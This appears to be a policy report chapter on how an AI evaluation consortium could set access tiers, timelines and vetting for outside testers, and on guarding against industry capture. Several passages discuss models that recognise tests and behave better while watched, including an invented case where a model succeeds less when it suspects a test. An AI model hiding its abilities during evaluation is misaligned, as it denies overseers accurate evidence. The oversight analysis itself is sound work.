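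Charnock and colleagues sort information into four groups: training data, the settings in which the developer will deploy the model, its internal test results, and its safeguards. For each group they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. As an example of minimal disclosure, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own. A statement like this could help a tester notice a gross error, but the tester can't check whether the statement is true. More detailed information can change how a tester interprets a result. For example, a model might fail to answer a dangerous question because of an instruction in its settings rather than a lack of knowledge.

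In the published record that Charnock and colleagues surveyed, some evaluators got no access before release, some got less than a week, and some assessments ran for more than 20 business days. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, had about a week or less. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually catch obvious problems but lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests.

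Even when the method stays the same, extra days of failed attempts lower the highest plausible success rate. Suppose a tester can make 20 independent attempts a day to get a model to do something dangerous, and every attempt fails. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest success rate consistent with that result is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of attempts.

| Business days | Attempts, all unsuccessful | Success rate the tester can't rule out |
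|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2.95% |
| 20 | 400 | 0.75% |

Neither test result shows that the model cannot do this. If people later make 100,000 similar attempts, the five-day result is consistent with up to about 2,950 successes, and the 20-day result with up to about 750.

When testers can't tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the test, they can save time by asking the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a liaison to manage communication. This reduces interruptions for engineers, but a liaison who screens every question can also keep testers away from the person whose answer might embarrass the developer. A tier should therefore give testers the right to interview people in specified jobs and to get written answers by a deadline.

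Evaluators who can see other members' results can avoid repeating work and notice when two tests disagree. They can also copy each other's mistakes, so they should finish a first round of testing independently before they exchange findings. Developers need narrower rights. They should learn quickly about a new way around safeguards that might affect their own models, but they don't need to see a rival's scores on an unreleased product.

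Charnock and colleagues note that choices about one part of access can limit the value of another. For example, a team with only three days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal test reports.

### Two published scales

Charnock and colleagues combine depth and information into three access levels:

| Access level | Depth | Information | When they think it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
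| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

They believe the levels correspond to three phrases in the EU Code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. Regulators may interpret the Code differently. They based the levels on published evaluations, existing standards, research and discussions with experts, but did not experimentally compare what the same testers find at each level.

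A consortium could use these names to avoid some arguments, but it shouldn't use them as its only tiers, because checking a claim about training data may require comprehensive information but only black-box use of the model. The suggested uses also raise the problem of who decides that an update is minor. If the developer does, it controls its own level of scrutiny. Requiring every update to take a short test at AL1, with a score that triggers AL2, would leave less to the developer's judgment.

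*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a different scale, which describes how far outsiders can rely on an auditor's conclusions. At each higher level of its four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), auditors take less on trust from the company and examine more of it, including how it uses its models internally and makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any materially significant deception by the company.

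The similar numbering makes the two scales easy to confuse. A team could have AL3 access to one model and never learn that the developer's staff have been using a more capable one for months. Its findings about the tested model might be excellent, but they would give little assurance about the company. A consortium should therefore report both the access a tester had and the assurance a reader can take from the result. It also shouldn't promise AAL-3 or AAL-4 until someone can deliver it. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that half of its scale is still out of reach, which is more credible because several of its contributors work for organizations that test AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits.

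### Matching security measures to access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to connect kinds of access with kinds of safeguard. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, which held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy experts, some from frontier developers. The study drew on 39 experts in total, including those consulted separately. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project, though Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert say the views are not necessarily Google's. They called their group SAFA-TF, but it is separate from the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, despite the shared initials.

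Their central tool is an Access–Risk Matrix. Its rows list the kinds of access an evaluator might get, such as model outputs, internal signals, training data or computing infrastructure, and its columns list the risks of that access. They rated a combination high if the access is a main means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it, medium if the access meaningfully helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. They then proposed technical, procedural and contractual measures for most of the risks.

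| What the evaluator gets | Risks rated high | Examples of proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Bypassing safeguards | A time-limited testing window; agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Read-only internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Secure hardware; no export of files; staff screening |
| Power to change internals | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; harmful use; access that outlasts the test | Isolated copies for further training; credentials that expire automatically |
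| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental exposure | Approval on a need-to-know basis; secure handling |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Security training; a duty to report leaks |

The matrix shows why a consortium should separate white-box access into reading a model's internals and changing them. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change the internals the riskiest kind of access, because someone could tamper with the model's behavior. Many questions can be answered by reading the internals alone. A tier that grants reading by default, and allows changes only on an isolated copy, greatly reduces risk while giving up little testing power.

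They also rated ordinary access to outputs as high risk for bypassing safeguards. This rating concerns the total risk, which matters less to a consortium than the risk a tester adds. If a million customers can already try to get around a product's safeguards, an authorized tester adds very little risk. The same access adds much more risk before release or with the filters off.

The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their examples come from outside third-party evaluation. In the closest one, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against handing out weights, but it is less relevant to testing through a controlled connection. The study also covers only closed models and leaves out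 access for government regulators.

The scheme has two gaps that matter to anyone who copies it. Its table of safeguards has no row for tampering with the model, which is the main danger of the riskiest access. Isolated copies for further training, listed under another heading, address only part of that danger. Hurel and colleagues also make developers responsible for every technical safeguard. This is practical because developers own the systems, but it lets a firm under test decide when the connection works and which software to block. A consortium should have the right to inspect those controls and to extend the testing period by any days lost.

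Better hardware might reduce the conflict. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running tests inside sealed hardware and checking everything that leaves it. Testers would see internal signals through a standard interface, but not the raw parameters. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale. Until then, supervised work at the developer's site is the more realistic way to do white-box testing.

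### Why access is not yet evidence

After leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the objection in its title and asked how to make the evaluation results useful. The objection is sound because a company can announce how many evaluators it admitted, but the public can't tell from that number whether they could have found a serious fault.

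Even a tester with full access to a model may not produce enough evidence to support a developer's claim about it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* separates what is being claimed from what was tested, and then considers whether the two match. Suppose a tester has full access to a model's internals for a month and finds that the model can't break into one simulated network. The developer then announces that the model can't help hackers. That claim covers every network and every kind of help, but the test covered only one of each. Stanford HAI makes a similar criticism of GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI reasoning.

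Models that recognize tests create another problem. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator, warns that a model capable of deception could behave well during a test and differently afterward, and argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including white-box access. This is a good reason to have a deep tier, but the access still has to produce a finding, and evaluators can't get one from a recording of a model's internal signals if nobody can interpret it.

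Evaluators acknowledge these limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

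A consortium can guard against this by requiring every report to state the question, the exact version tested, how much access and time the testers had, and anything they requested but did not get. It should also let testers answer "we could not tell". Otherwise, testers who run out of time have to either raise an alarm without enough evidence or say the model is safe when they don't believe it.

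### Deciding who qualifies

Well-designed tiers are of little use if a developer can exclude the testers it fears. Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign customer tiers. Developers can assign them, which is fast but lacks independent checks. Regulators can set legal thresholds, which carry authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body certifies each decision. The same reasoning supports having a consortium's own staff admit testers under published criteria, with developers allowed to submit evidence but not to decide.

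Security vetting should become stricter as the possible harm grows. For the lower tiers, the consortium might check how an applicant stores transcripts and protects its accounts. For work with model internals, it could also screen individual staff and inspect their equipment. Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory security assessment of each evaluator before access begins. The consortium should do this assessment once on behalf of all developers.

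Competence varies by subject, and a team that is excellent at attacking computer networks may know nothing about biological viruses. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors with tiered certifications and endorsements for particular specialties. The consortium could test applicants by giving them an older model with known flaws and seeing which they find. This is fairer to newcomers than requiring years of experience with frontier models, which people can get only if developers have already given them access.

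Conflicts of interest can come from shares, consulting contracts or the hope of a job. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for waiting periods when people move between developers and auditors in either direction. A rule against any past connection would exclude nearly all specialists. A workable rule might accept disclosed past work at the lower tiers, but bar people from deep tests of a developer that employed them in the previous year or whose shares they own. One developer's employees should never examine a rival's internals. Charnock and colleagues note that even honest evaluators who serve several developers can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

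Foreign members are harder to accommodate because the law may forbid a developer from giving certain people access. A consortium should verify nationality in advance, state which law restricts which tier, and apply the restriction to individuals where the law allows. An excluded evaluator could still write a test, have cleared staff run it, and receive the scores. This is much worse than following up a surprising answer in person, but better than nothing. If nobody can name a law or a specific harm, "national security" may be a pretext for excluding a strict tester.

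Small evaluators may meet every requirement except having a secure facility, which they can't afford. Suppose such a facility costs $1 million a year. Six evaluators would pay $6 million in total to have one each, while the hypothetical consortium could run two shared ones for $2 million, or 2% of its budget. Small teams could also work at the developer's site, but the developer might watch their screens and learn their test questions. Bucknall and colleagues' point about mutual privacy supports letting these teams use a shared facility or bring their questions in encrypted form.

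When the consortium refuses an applicant, it should explain in writing which criterion the applicant failed and what evidence shows this. An applicant can't correct or appeal a vague reason such as "not a good fit." If the evidence is sensitive, the applicant could receive a summary while the appeal body sees the full version. Deadlines matter as much as reasons, because a developer may release the model before the consortium decides. The consortium might allow itself 10 business days to decide on applications for confidential testing and 20 for work with model internals. If it missed the deadline, the application would go straight to appeal.

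The person who hears the appeal must not be a competitor. This rules out developers, and also other evaluators, who might gain a contract if the applicant loses. A retired judge, helped by a technical adviser with no stake in the outcome, would be a better choice. The appeal should take no more than another ten business days. Meanwhile, the applicant should be able to work at the highest tier it undisputedly qualifies for, so that a weak objection to one kind of access doesn't stop all its work.

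### One invented model in four tiers

The following tiers apply the procedure to a hypothetical model that its developer wants to sell as a programming assistant. Only the 20 days for confidential testing follow a published figure, from the EU Code. The other numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Tier | Entry condition | Right | Duty | Minimum business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | A verified identity and agreement to the testing rules | Test the product as customers get it, without losing the account for good-faith attempts to defeat safeguards | Report serious flaws to the developer and the consortium within three days | 20, starting no later than release day |
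| Confidential testing with safeguards reduced | A security check, proven skill in the subject, and disclosure of conflicts | Test an unreleased version with refusals and filters off | Encrypt transcripts and report dangerous abilities within 24 hours | 20, all before release |
| On-site work with internals and reasoning records | Staff screening, and a written question that confidential testing can't answer | Read internal signals and raw reasoning, change an isolated copy, and interview engineers | Remove only reviewed notes and results, and accept a log of all work | 30, all before release |
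| Embedded access | Named staff whom the consortium selects, with no current financial tie to any developer | Observe training, internal use and safety decisions, with access close to an employee's | Protect trade secrets and report to the consortium every month | 120, renewable with different staff |

Suppose testers have the model try to break into a simulated company network. With safeguards off, it succeeds in 60 of 200 attempts, or 30%. Through the public interface, it succeeds in 1 of 200, or 0.5%. The developer could truthfully advertise the second figure, but only the comparison shows that the model has the ability and that the safeguards are suppressing it. If a customer finds a reliable way around the safeguards, the success rate could rise much closer to 30%.

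On-site work might then show that the 30% is too low. According to the reasoning records, the model suspected a test in 80 of the 200 attempts without safeguards. It succeeded in 12 of those 80 (15%) and in 48 of the other 120 (40%). It may have held back when it suspected a test, or the harder tasks may have looked more artificial, which would produce the same pattern. Testers with access to the model's internals could try to suppress the signals associated with recognizing a test and repeat the same tasks. Confidential testers couldn't do that, so the question justifies the higher tier.

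None of these tests would reveal whether the developer's engineers already use the version without safeguards on the company's own network, or whether anyone monitors it. An embedded evaluator could find out, but a consortium that only wanted to know whether customers could misuse the product would have no reason to demand embedded access.

The reporting duties in the table concern the developer and the consortium. The table doesn't specify what testers may publish or whether every developer, whatever its size, must offer all four tiers.

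### How access tiers go wrong

A consortium can start to base tiers on fees instead of need. In the invented example consortium, the three large developers might ask for full test results in return for their larger fees and offer the small developers only summaries. Yet a small developer may have the most urgent need for a warning about a shared weakness, and an evaluator that pays nothing may need the deepest access. A designer can check whether the consortium is selling access by asking whether an applicant's tier would change if it paid a different fee to investigate the same question.

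Other tiers look generous but have conditions that no outsider can meet. A developer might offer full access to a model's internals to any organization that has its own secure building, five years' experience with frontier models and no past dealings with the industry. Each condition sounds sensible, but together they may exclude everyone. The consortium should publish how many organizations applied to each tier, how many it admitted, and how long each decision took. If a tier goes a year without an outside tester, the consortium should revise the conditions or stop advertising the tier.

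Late access is the easiest failure to overlook because the tester does eventually get access. For the invented model, confidential testing takes 20 business days. If the testers need five more to write up and check their findings, and the developer needs ten to fix a serious fault and retest, access has to begin 35 business days, or seven weeks, before release. If the developer gives access only one week before release, the testers have time for just a brief check and the developer has no time to fix a serious fault.

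A reader commenting on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* proposed requiring developers to give at least one person at METR access to a model once ten people at the developer can use it. One person can't carry out a full evaluation, but the rule would stop a developer from keeping a model's existence secret until the last week. The commenter also suggested software that would show evaluators when access permissions changed, with code names for models or people if necessary.

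A model tested early may change substantially before release, as Charnock and colleagues warn. Testers should therefore do their slow work on an early version and repeat the decisive tests on the version the developer will sell. A developer that changes that version should have to show that the old results still apply or give the testers more days.

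## Whether the same rules for everyone prevent capture

A uniform rule gives every member the same duties, whatever its size or power. For example, it might require 20 days of outside testing for every new model. Such a rule stops several kinds of capture by banning special treatment that could let a powerful developer gain control, but it does little when the rule suits one member far better than the others.

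### The case for uniform rules

Evaluators now negotiate alone with much stronger companies. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, blames the companies' bargaining power, which he says lets them almost dictate terms.

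A uniform minimum of 20 days would take testing time out of the negotiation. SecureBio wouldn't have to risk its relationship with OpenAI by asking for more time. OpenAI could grant the time without giving its rivals a head start, because they would have to wait too. Readers could also compare the results more easily, because every tester would have had at least 20 days.

Uniform rules also make favors harder to ask for. A developer that wants to skip a ten-day test has to persuade the consortium to drop it for everyone, which lets its competitors release ten days sooner. It may still try, but it has to argue that the test is bad, and any rival that has already paid for it has a reason to object.

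Buchanan and Congleton, in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest*, developed a general version of this argument and applied it to democratic government. They claim that majority rule leads to discrimination because a winning coalition will serve its own members at other people's expense unless something prevents it. Their generality principle is a constitutional ban on majorities treating people or groups differently. They defend it partly on grounds of fairness but mainly on grounds of political efficiency, because a coalition that can't push costs onto outsiders has less reason to vote for wasteful measures.

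In a hypothetical consortium of eight members, five form a coalition that can decide who has to take a new test. The test costs each tested developer $5 million. Each test also benefits all eight members a little by preventing accidents that would damage the whole industry's reputation.

| Benefit of each test to each member | Who takes the test | Net result for each coalition member | Net result for each outsider | Total for all eight |
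|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 million | Three outsiders | +$2.4 million | −$2.6 million | +$4.2 million |
| $0.8 million | All eight | +$1.4 million | +$1.4 million | +$11.2 million |
| $0.5 million | Three outsiders | +$1.5 million | −$3.5 million | −$3.0 million |
| $0.5 million | All eight | −$1.0 million | −$1.0 million | −$8.0 million |

A coalition that is free to discriminate will test only the outsiders, whether the benefit is $0.8 million or $0.5 million. If it has to treat everyone alike, it will test all eight when the benefit is $0.8 million, which raises the total from $4.2 million to $11.2 million. When the benefit is $0.5 million, it will test nobody, which raises the total from a $3 million loss to zero.

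In *On Treating Like Cases Alike*, a review of the book, De Jasay calls it "enormously ambitious" and describes the hoped-for result as politics without winning and losing coalitions, since none could take wealth from another. In a later chapter, *Generality and the political agenda*, Buchanan and Congleton acknowledge that they developed their argument largely through "highly abstract and grossly simplified examples". The invented vote has the same weakness, because it assumes that a test costs every developer the same amount and that a loss of $5 million hurts them all equally.

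### Offering every evaluator the same access

A consortium can apply the generality principle to access with one clause requiring a developer that gives a qualified evaluator access under a tier to offer the same access, for the same length of time, to every evaluator in that tier. Trade treaties use a similar promise, called most-favored-nation treatment, to stop a country from giving one trading partner better terms than the rest.

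Suppose ten evaluators qualify for confidential testing, and a developer gives 30 days with a new model to one that has always written lenient reports, but only 20 to the other nine. The clause lets those nine claim 30 days as well, so the developer can no longer use testing time to reward lenient evaluators or punish strict ones. Evaluators can only make a claim if they know what the others got, so developers should have to register every grant of access with the consortium within a day or two.

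The clause can also lead developers to offer less access. If 30 days of access for one evaluator cost the developer $300,000 in computing and staff time, offering it to all ten could cost $3 million. The developer might cap everyone's access at 20 days instead. Evaluators would then have equal access, but the best-informed of them would know less than before.

A designer can reduce this problem by limiting the number of places and letting the consortium fill them by lottery from the qualified evaluators who apply. This is the only practical version for embedded access, since no developer can host ten outside teams in its offices. The clause might also let a developer try a new kind of access with one evaluator for 60 days, if the consortium chooses the evaluator.

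The consortium must control the definition of each tier, or developers can easily avoid the clause requiring the same rules for everyone. A developer could otherwise create a tier for "evaluators with two years' experience of our internal testing software" when only one evaluator qualifies.

### Who writes the rule

A rule can apply equally to every company but suit only one kind. For example, a rule might require every developer to monitor how people use its models and suspend abusive accounts within 24 hours. A company that sells access through its own servers probably does this already. An open-weight developer, which publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, often can't see what users do and has no accounts to suspend.

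*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes this point about monitoring and adds that open-weight developers can't guarantee other safeguards either, because anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards, often with little computing power. The 24-hour rule would therefore effectively ban open-weight models, although it doesn't mention them.

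A ban might be right for a sufficiently dangerous model. Ball thought in April 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their additional risks, but he expected this could change with later models. The consortium should decide the question openly, with evidence about the danger, rather than end up with a ban by accident because companies with closed models drafted the monitoring rule.

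One way to avoid this is to define the duty by its result. The consortium could require every developer to show that people who get its product can't use it to obtain practical help with a biological weapon. A closed developer could meet the requirement with filters and monitoring. An open-weight developer would have to pass with all removable safeguards taken out, because users could do the same. That test is harder because the risk is greater, but an open-weight model that lacks the dangerous knowledge would pass.

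However, results are harder to check than procedures. A consortium can verify in an afternoon that a developer has a monitoring team, but it may need weeks to find out whether a model can help with a weapon. Large members may therefore have an honest reason to prefer procedural rules, even though those rules also suit them.

### On whom the cost falls

If a rule requires every developer to pay for the same $5 million test, a developer that earns $50 million a year pays 1,000 times as much relative to revenue as one that earns $50 billion. The test costs the smaller developer 10% of its revenue and the larger one 0.01%.

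Real rules may be less lopsided, because the work of complying often grows with the company. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives audit fees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that tightened financial reporting. Among companies that filed the new reports on their internal controls, median audit fees for 2004 were 1.14% of revenue for those with a market value up to $75 million and 0.13% for those above $1 billion. Relative to revenue, the smallest companies paid about nine times as much as the largest. The ratio was about the same the year before, but fees rose by half a percentage point of revenue for the smallest companies and 0.06 points for the largest. Testing a very capable model will probably also take more work than testing a weak one, so the ratio of 1,000 is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

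Even a much smaller gap can give a large developer a reason to support an expensive rule. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a dominant company can profit by raising its competitors' costs. Selling below cost to drive out a rival means losing money now in the hope of higher profits later. Raising the rival's costs can increase profits immediately, even if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs sells less or charges more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

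Their model has one dominant company and many small ones. The strategy pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant company's own average cost. If the dominant company keeps its output the same, the price increase is

Δp = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small companies' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), and σ is the dominant company's market share. The term ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly small companies expand their output when it rises.

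For example, suppose a dominant company has 60% of the market and εₛ is 2. If customers have few alternatives and ε is 0.5, each extra dollar of cost for the small companies raises the price by about 62 cents. The dominant company gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than that. If customers can easily do without the product and ε is 2, the price rises by only 29 cents, so the dominant company has less to gain.

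A one-time safety test doesn't fit this formula very well, because it costs the same whether the developer serves a thousand customers or a million, so it doesn't raise the cost of serving one more. But it can make a small developer's whole business unprofitable. Salop and Scheffman also include this case, in which a large enough rise in average costs drives some small firms out and keeps others from entering. A duty to have people review a sample of all conversations fits the formula better, since its cost grows with use.

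Identical terms can raise rivals' costs even when everyone accepts them. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage contract. All the companies paid the same wage, but it raised costs more for small companies, which relied on labor, than for dominant companies, which had more machinery. In AI testing, a rule that specialists must spend 500 hours writing new questions for each model could have a similar effect if large developers had already automated most of that work.

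Small members won't necessarily oppose such a rule. According to Salop and Scheffman, higher costs can raise the profits of a whole industry if barriers keep newcomers out. Eight existing members might therefore all vote for an expensive entry test that a company not yet founded would have to pay for.

An expensive test can still be justified. Salop and Scheffman ask separately whether the dominant company profits, whether its rivals suffer, and whether consumers lose. If a test makes customers trust AI products more, demand may rise and customers may be better off even at a higher price. A test that prevents a disaster also benefits people who never buy the product, and Salop and Scheffman's model leaves them out.

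### What happened after a European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a partial test of these ideas, because its main duties apply to large and small companies alike. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, hosting, audience measurement and similar services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

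Authorities began enforcing the GDPR on May 25, 2018. A week later, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down about 15% from 14.5. Roughly three-quarters of that drop came within days of the enforcement date, so it is hard to attribute to anything else.

Sites tended to keep the largest vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured the resulting market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the market shares in percent. Four vendors with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index for all vendors rose from 146 to 171 in the first week, or about 17%. In advertising it rose by 25%, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

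By the end of the year the overall index was back at 146, while advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated than before. These figures are much weaker evidence of lasting harm than those from the first week. Johnson and colleagues put less trust in the later figures because there was no clean comparison group for them and the industry was changing anyway. Regulators issued no fines to this industry until the end of 2020, so stricter enforcement might have had a different effect. Johnson and colleagues counted how many sites used each vendor and didn't measure prices. Even an index of 171 is far below 2,500, the level at which US regulators then called a market highly concentrated.

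The study shows that a rule that doesn't favor large suppliers can still lead customers to favor them, though it doesn't show that Google captured the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have expected large vendors to have better products or to comply more reliably. A bank that has to buy a tested AI model might likewise choose a famous developer over a small one that is still waiting for its results. To limit this, a consortium could give small developers an equal place in the testing queue and publish a simple list of models that have met the same standard, although neither step would remove buyers' preference for familiar names.

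### Who interprets the rule

Treating similar cases alike requires someone to decide which cases are similar. If developers decide for themselves which models count as minor updates, the same written rule can mean different things at different companies.

US securities law shows how flexible a definition can be. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting, and an outside auditor to check that assessment. The audit requirement has never applied to most companies with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, which excludes those of "affiliates" such as directors and large investors.

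Companies have some discretion over who counts as an affiliate. The usual cutoff is a 10% stake, but some use 5% (Dharmapala 2023, *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*). For example, a company might be worth $85 million, with directors who own 5% of the shares and a largest investor who owns 8%. With the 10% cutoff, the investor is an outsider, so the float is 95% of $85 million, or $80.75 million, and the company needs the auditor's check. With the 5% cutoff, the investor is an affiliate, so the float is $73.95 million and the company is exempt.

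Dharmapala describes a 2016 study in which Feng Gao looked for this behavior in 716 companies with market values between $75 million and $150 million. Companies that could expect higher compliance costs counted more of their shares as belonging to affiliates.

A consortium should therefore have its own staff interpret the rules, and should publish each interpretation with the reasons. If one developer gets a ten-day extension because its test equipment failed, any other developer whose equipment fails should get the same extension. This extends the clause on equal access from evaluators to developers.

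Published interpretations can favor large members even if the staff are unbiased. A developer that releases 12 models a year asks far more questions than one that releases a single model, so most precedents will come from its circumstances and its lawyers' arguments. Small developers and evaluators should be able to comment before a ruling becomes a precedent, even when the case isn't theirs.

### Who can leave

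Uniform rules in a voluntary consortium have to be acceptable to the companies they bind, which lowers the standard. For example, suppose eight members would accept at most 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 25 and 30 days of testing for each model. If every member has to agree, the longest testing period they can adopt is five days, although seven of them would accept ten.

| Votes needed, out of eight | Longest test that can pass | Members who would have accepted only a shorter test |
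|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 days | 0 |
| 6 or 7 | 10 days | 1 |
| 5 | 15 days | 3 |

A majority of five members triples the standard to 15 days. The EU Code's 20 days would fall one vote short, because only four members would accept it.

Majority voting also limits how much a member can gain by bluffing. Under unanimity, a developer that would accept 20 days can lower the standard to two by claiming that it will accept no more than two. Under the five-vote rule, the same false claim would lower the standard only from 15 days to ten, because six other members would still accept at least ten.

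The three outvoted members can leave, however, so the threat of exit affects the standard as well as the budget. If they leave, the remaining five can raise the test to 20 days by four votes to one, but the three that left no longer take any test. If those three make the most capable models, the public is probably worse off than with a ten-day test for everyone.

A consortium could instead set a low uniform minimum and let each member publicly commit to more. If all eight members tested one model each for as long as they would accept, they would do 135 days of testing in total. The 15-day rule would produce 120 days if everyone stayed, and the five-day rule only 40. But the extra days would be voluntary, and the most reluctant developer would still do only five. Members might also reduce their testing toward the minimum once they saw competitors doing so. The consortium should therefore publish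 how many days each member promised and how many it completed.

### What companies do to stay under a threshold

Proportionate rules demand more of a company as a stated measure rises. They can spare a small developer a test it can't afford, but they also give companies a reason to keep that measure low. Researchers could study how companies respond to such a threshold because US regulators repeatedly postponed Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley for companies below $75 million.

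Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some small firms stayed small to avoid the law. According to a 2008 draft of the paper, they compared companies below the size threshold with somewhat larger ones that the law already covered and that couldn't easily escape it. They measured how the difference between the two groups changed from 1999–2001, before the law, to 2003–2005. The sample contained 6,946 observations, each covering one company for one year.

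After the law, the exempt companies were 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float that remained below $75 million the following year than expected from the comparison group. Across the whole sample, 77% of observations were below that threshold. Relative to the comparison group, the exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter of their financial year, when their float was measured under the law.

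Managers may have done this to save shareholders money or to avoid closer scrutiny of themselves. Gao and colleagues did not separate the two motives. They also did not try to establish whether the exemption was good for society overall, which it could be if its savings outweighed the lost investment.

Later evidence suggests a smaller problem. Dharmapala collected public floats from company filings for 1993 to 2015 and estimated how many observations would have been just below $75 million without the threshold. After the law, there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 expected, an excess of about 13%. There was no detectable excess before the law. Nearly all of the excess after the law came between 2003 and 2009, and it had virtually disappeared by 2010–2015, even though Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010.

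The small excess might mean that complying was cheap or that keeping the float down was expensive. Dharmapala can't rule out the second explanation but doubts that the burden of complying was as large as people often claimed. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. GAO warned that its sample of 96 companies did not represent all public companies.

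The exemption may also make companies' accounts less reliable. GAO examined 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 26 of the 44 that were not exempt (59%). These figures don't show that the exemption caused the difference, because smaller companies tend to have weaker controls anyway. The sample also included only companies that had made an error, so the figures don't measure how often exempt companies make one.

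AI developers may find it easier to stay under a threshold than these companies did. Keeping a share price down costs the owners money, but a developer could keep a model's score down by running the qualifying test with poor tools and then giving customers better ones. The consortium or an evaluator should therefore run the test.

### Identical duties, capability and company size

A consortium can give every developer the same duties, or it can increase duties with a model's capability or a company's size. Members can game each design in a different way.

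| Design | How a member could game it | What it means for open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Identical duties | Draft the duty to match its own existing practice | They may be unable to comply with duties such as monitoring accounts |
| Duties scaled to capability | Hold down a model's score, or set the threshold just above its next model | They face deep tests only if their models are capable, but have to pass without removable safeguards |
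| Duties scaled to company size | Put a model in a small affiliate, or keep revenue low while investors cover the costs | A small company could release a dangerous model with little testing, and nobody could recall it |

Identical duties are the easiest to explain and leave members the least room to bargain, but they waste effort. If a small company's model can barely write a working program, testers will learn little from spending 20 days trying to make it break into a bank. A consortium can avoid that waste by making the shared test very light, but then the test will be too light for the most capable models.

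Company size is easy to measure and tracks the ability to pay. In securities law, it also tracks how much investors could lose. Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in May 2026 to give lighter duties to about 80% of public companies, which account for 6.5% of total public float. Most of investors' money would still be in companies with full duties. The harm an AI model can do is not tied to its developer's revenue in this way, since a company with 30 employees could publish a model that helps people make weapons.

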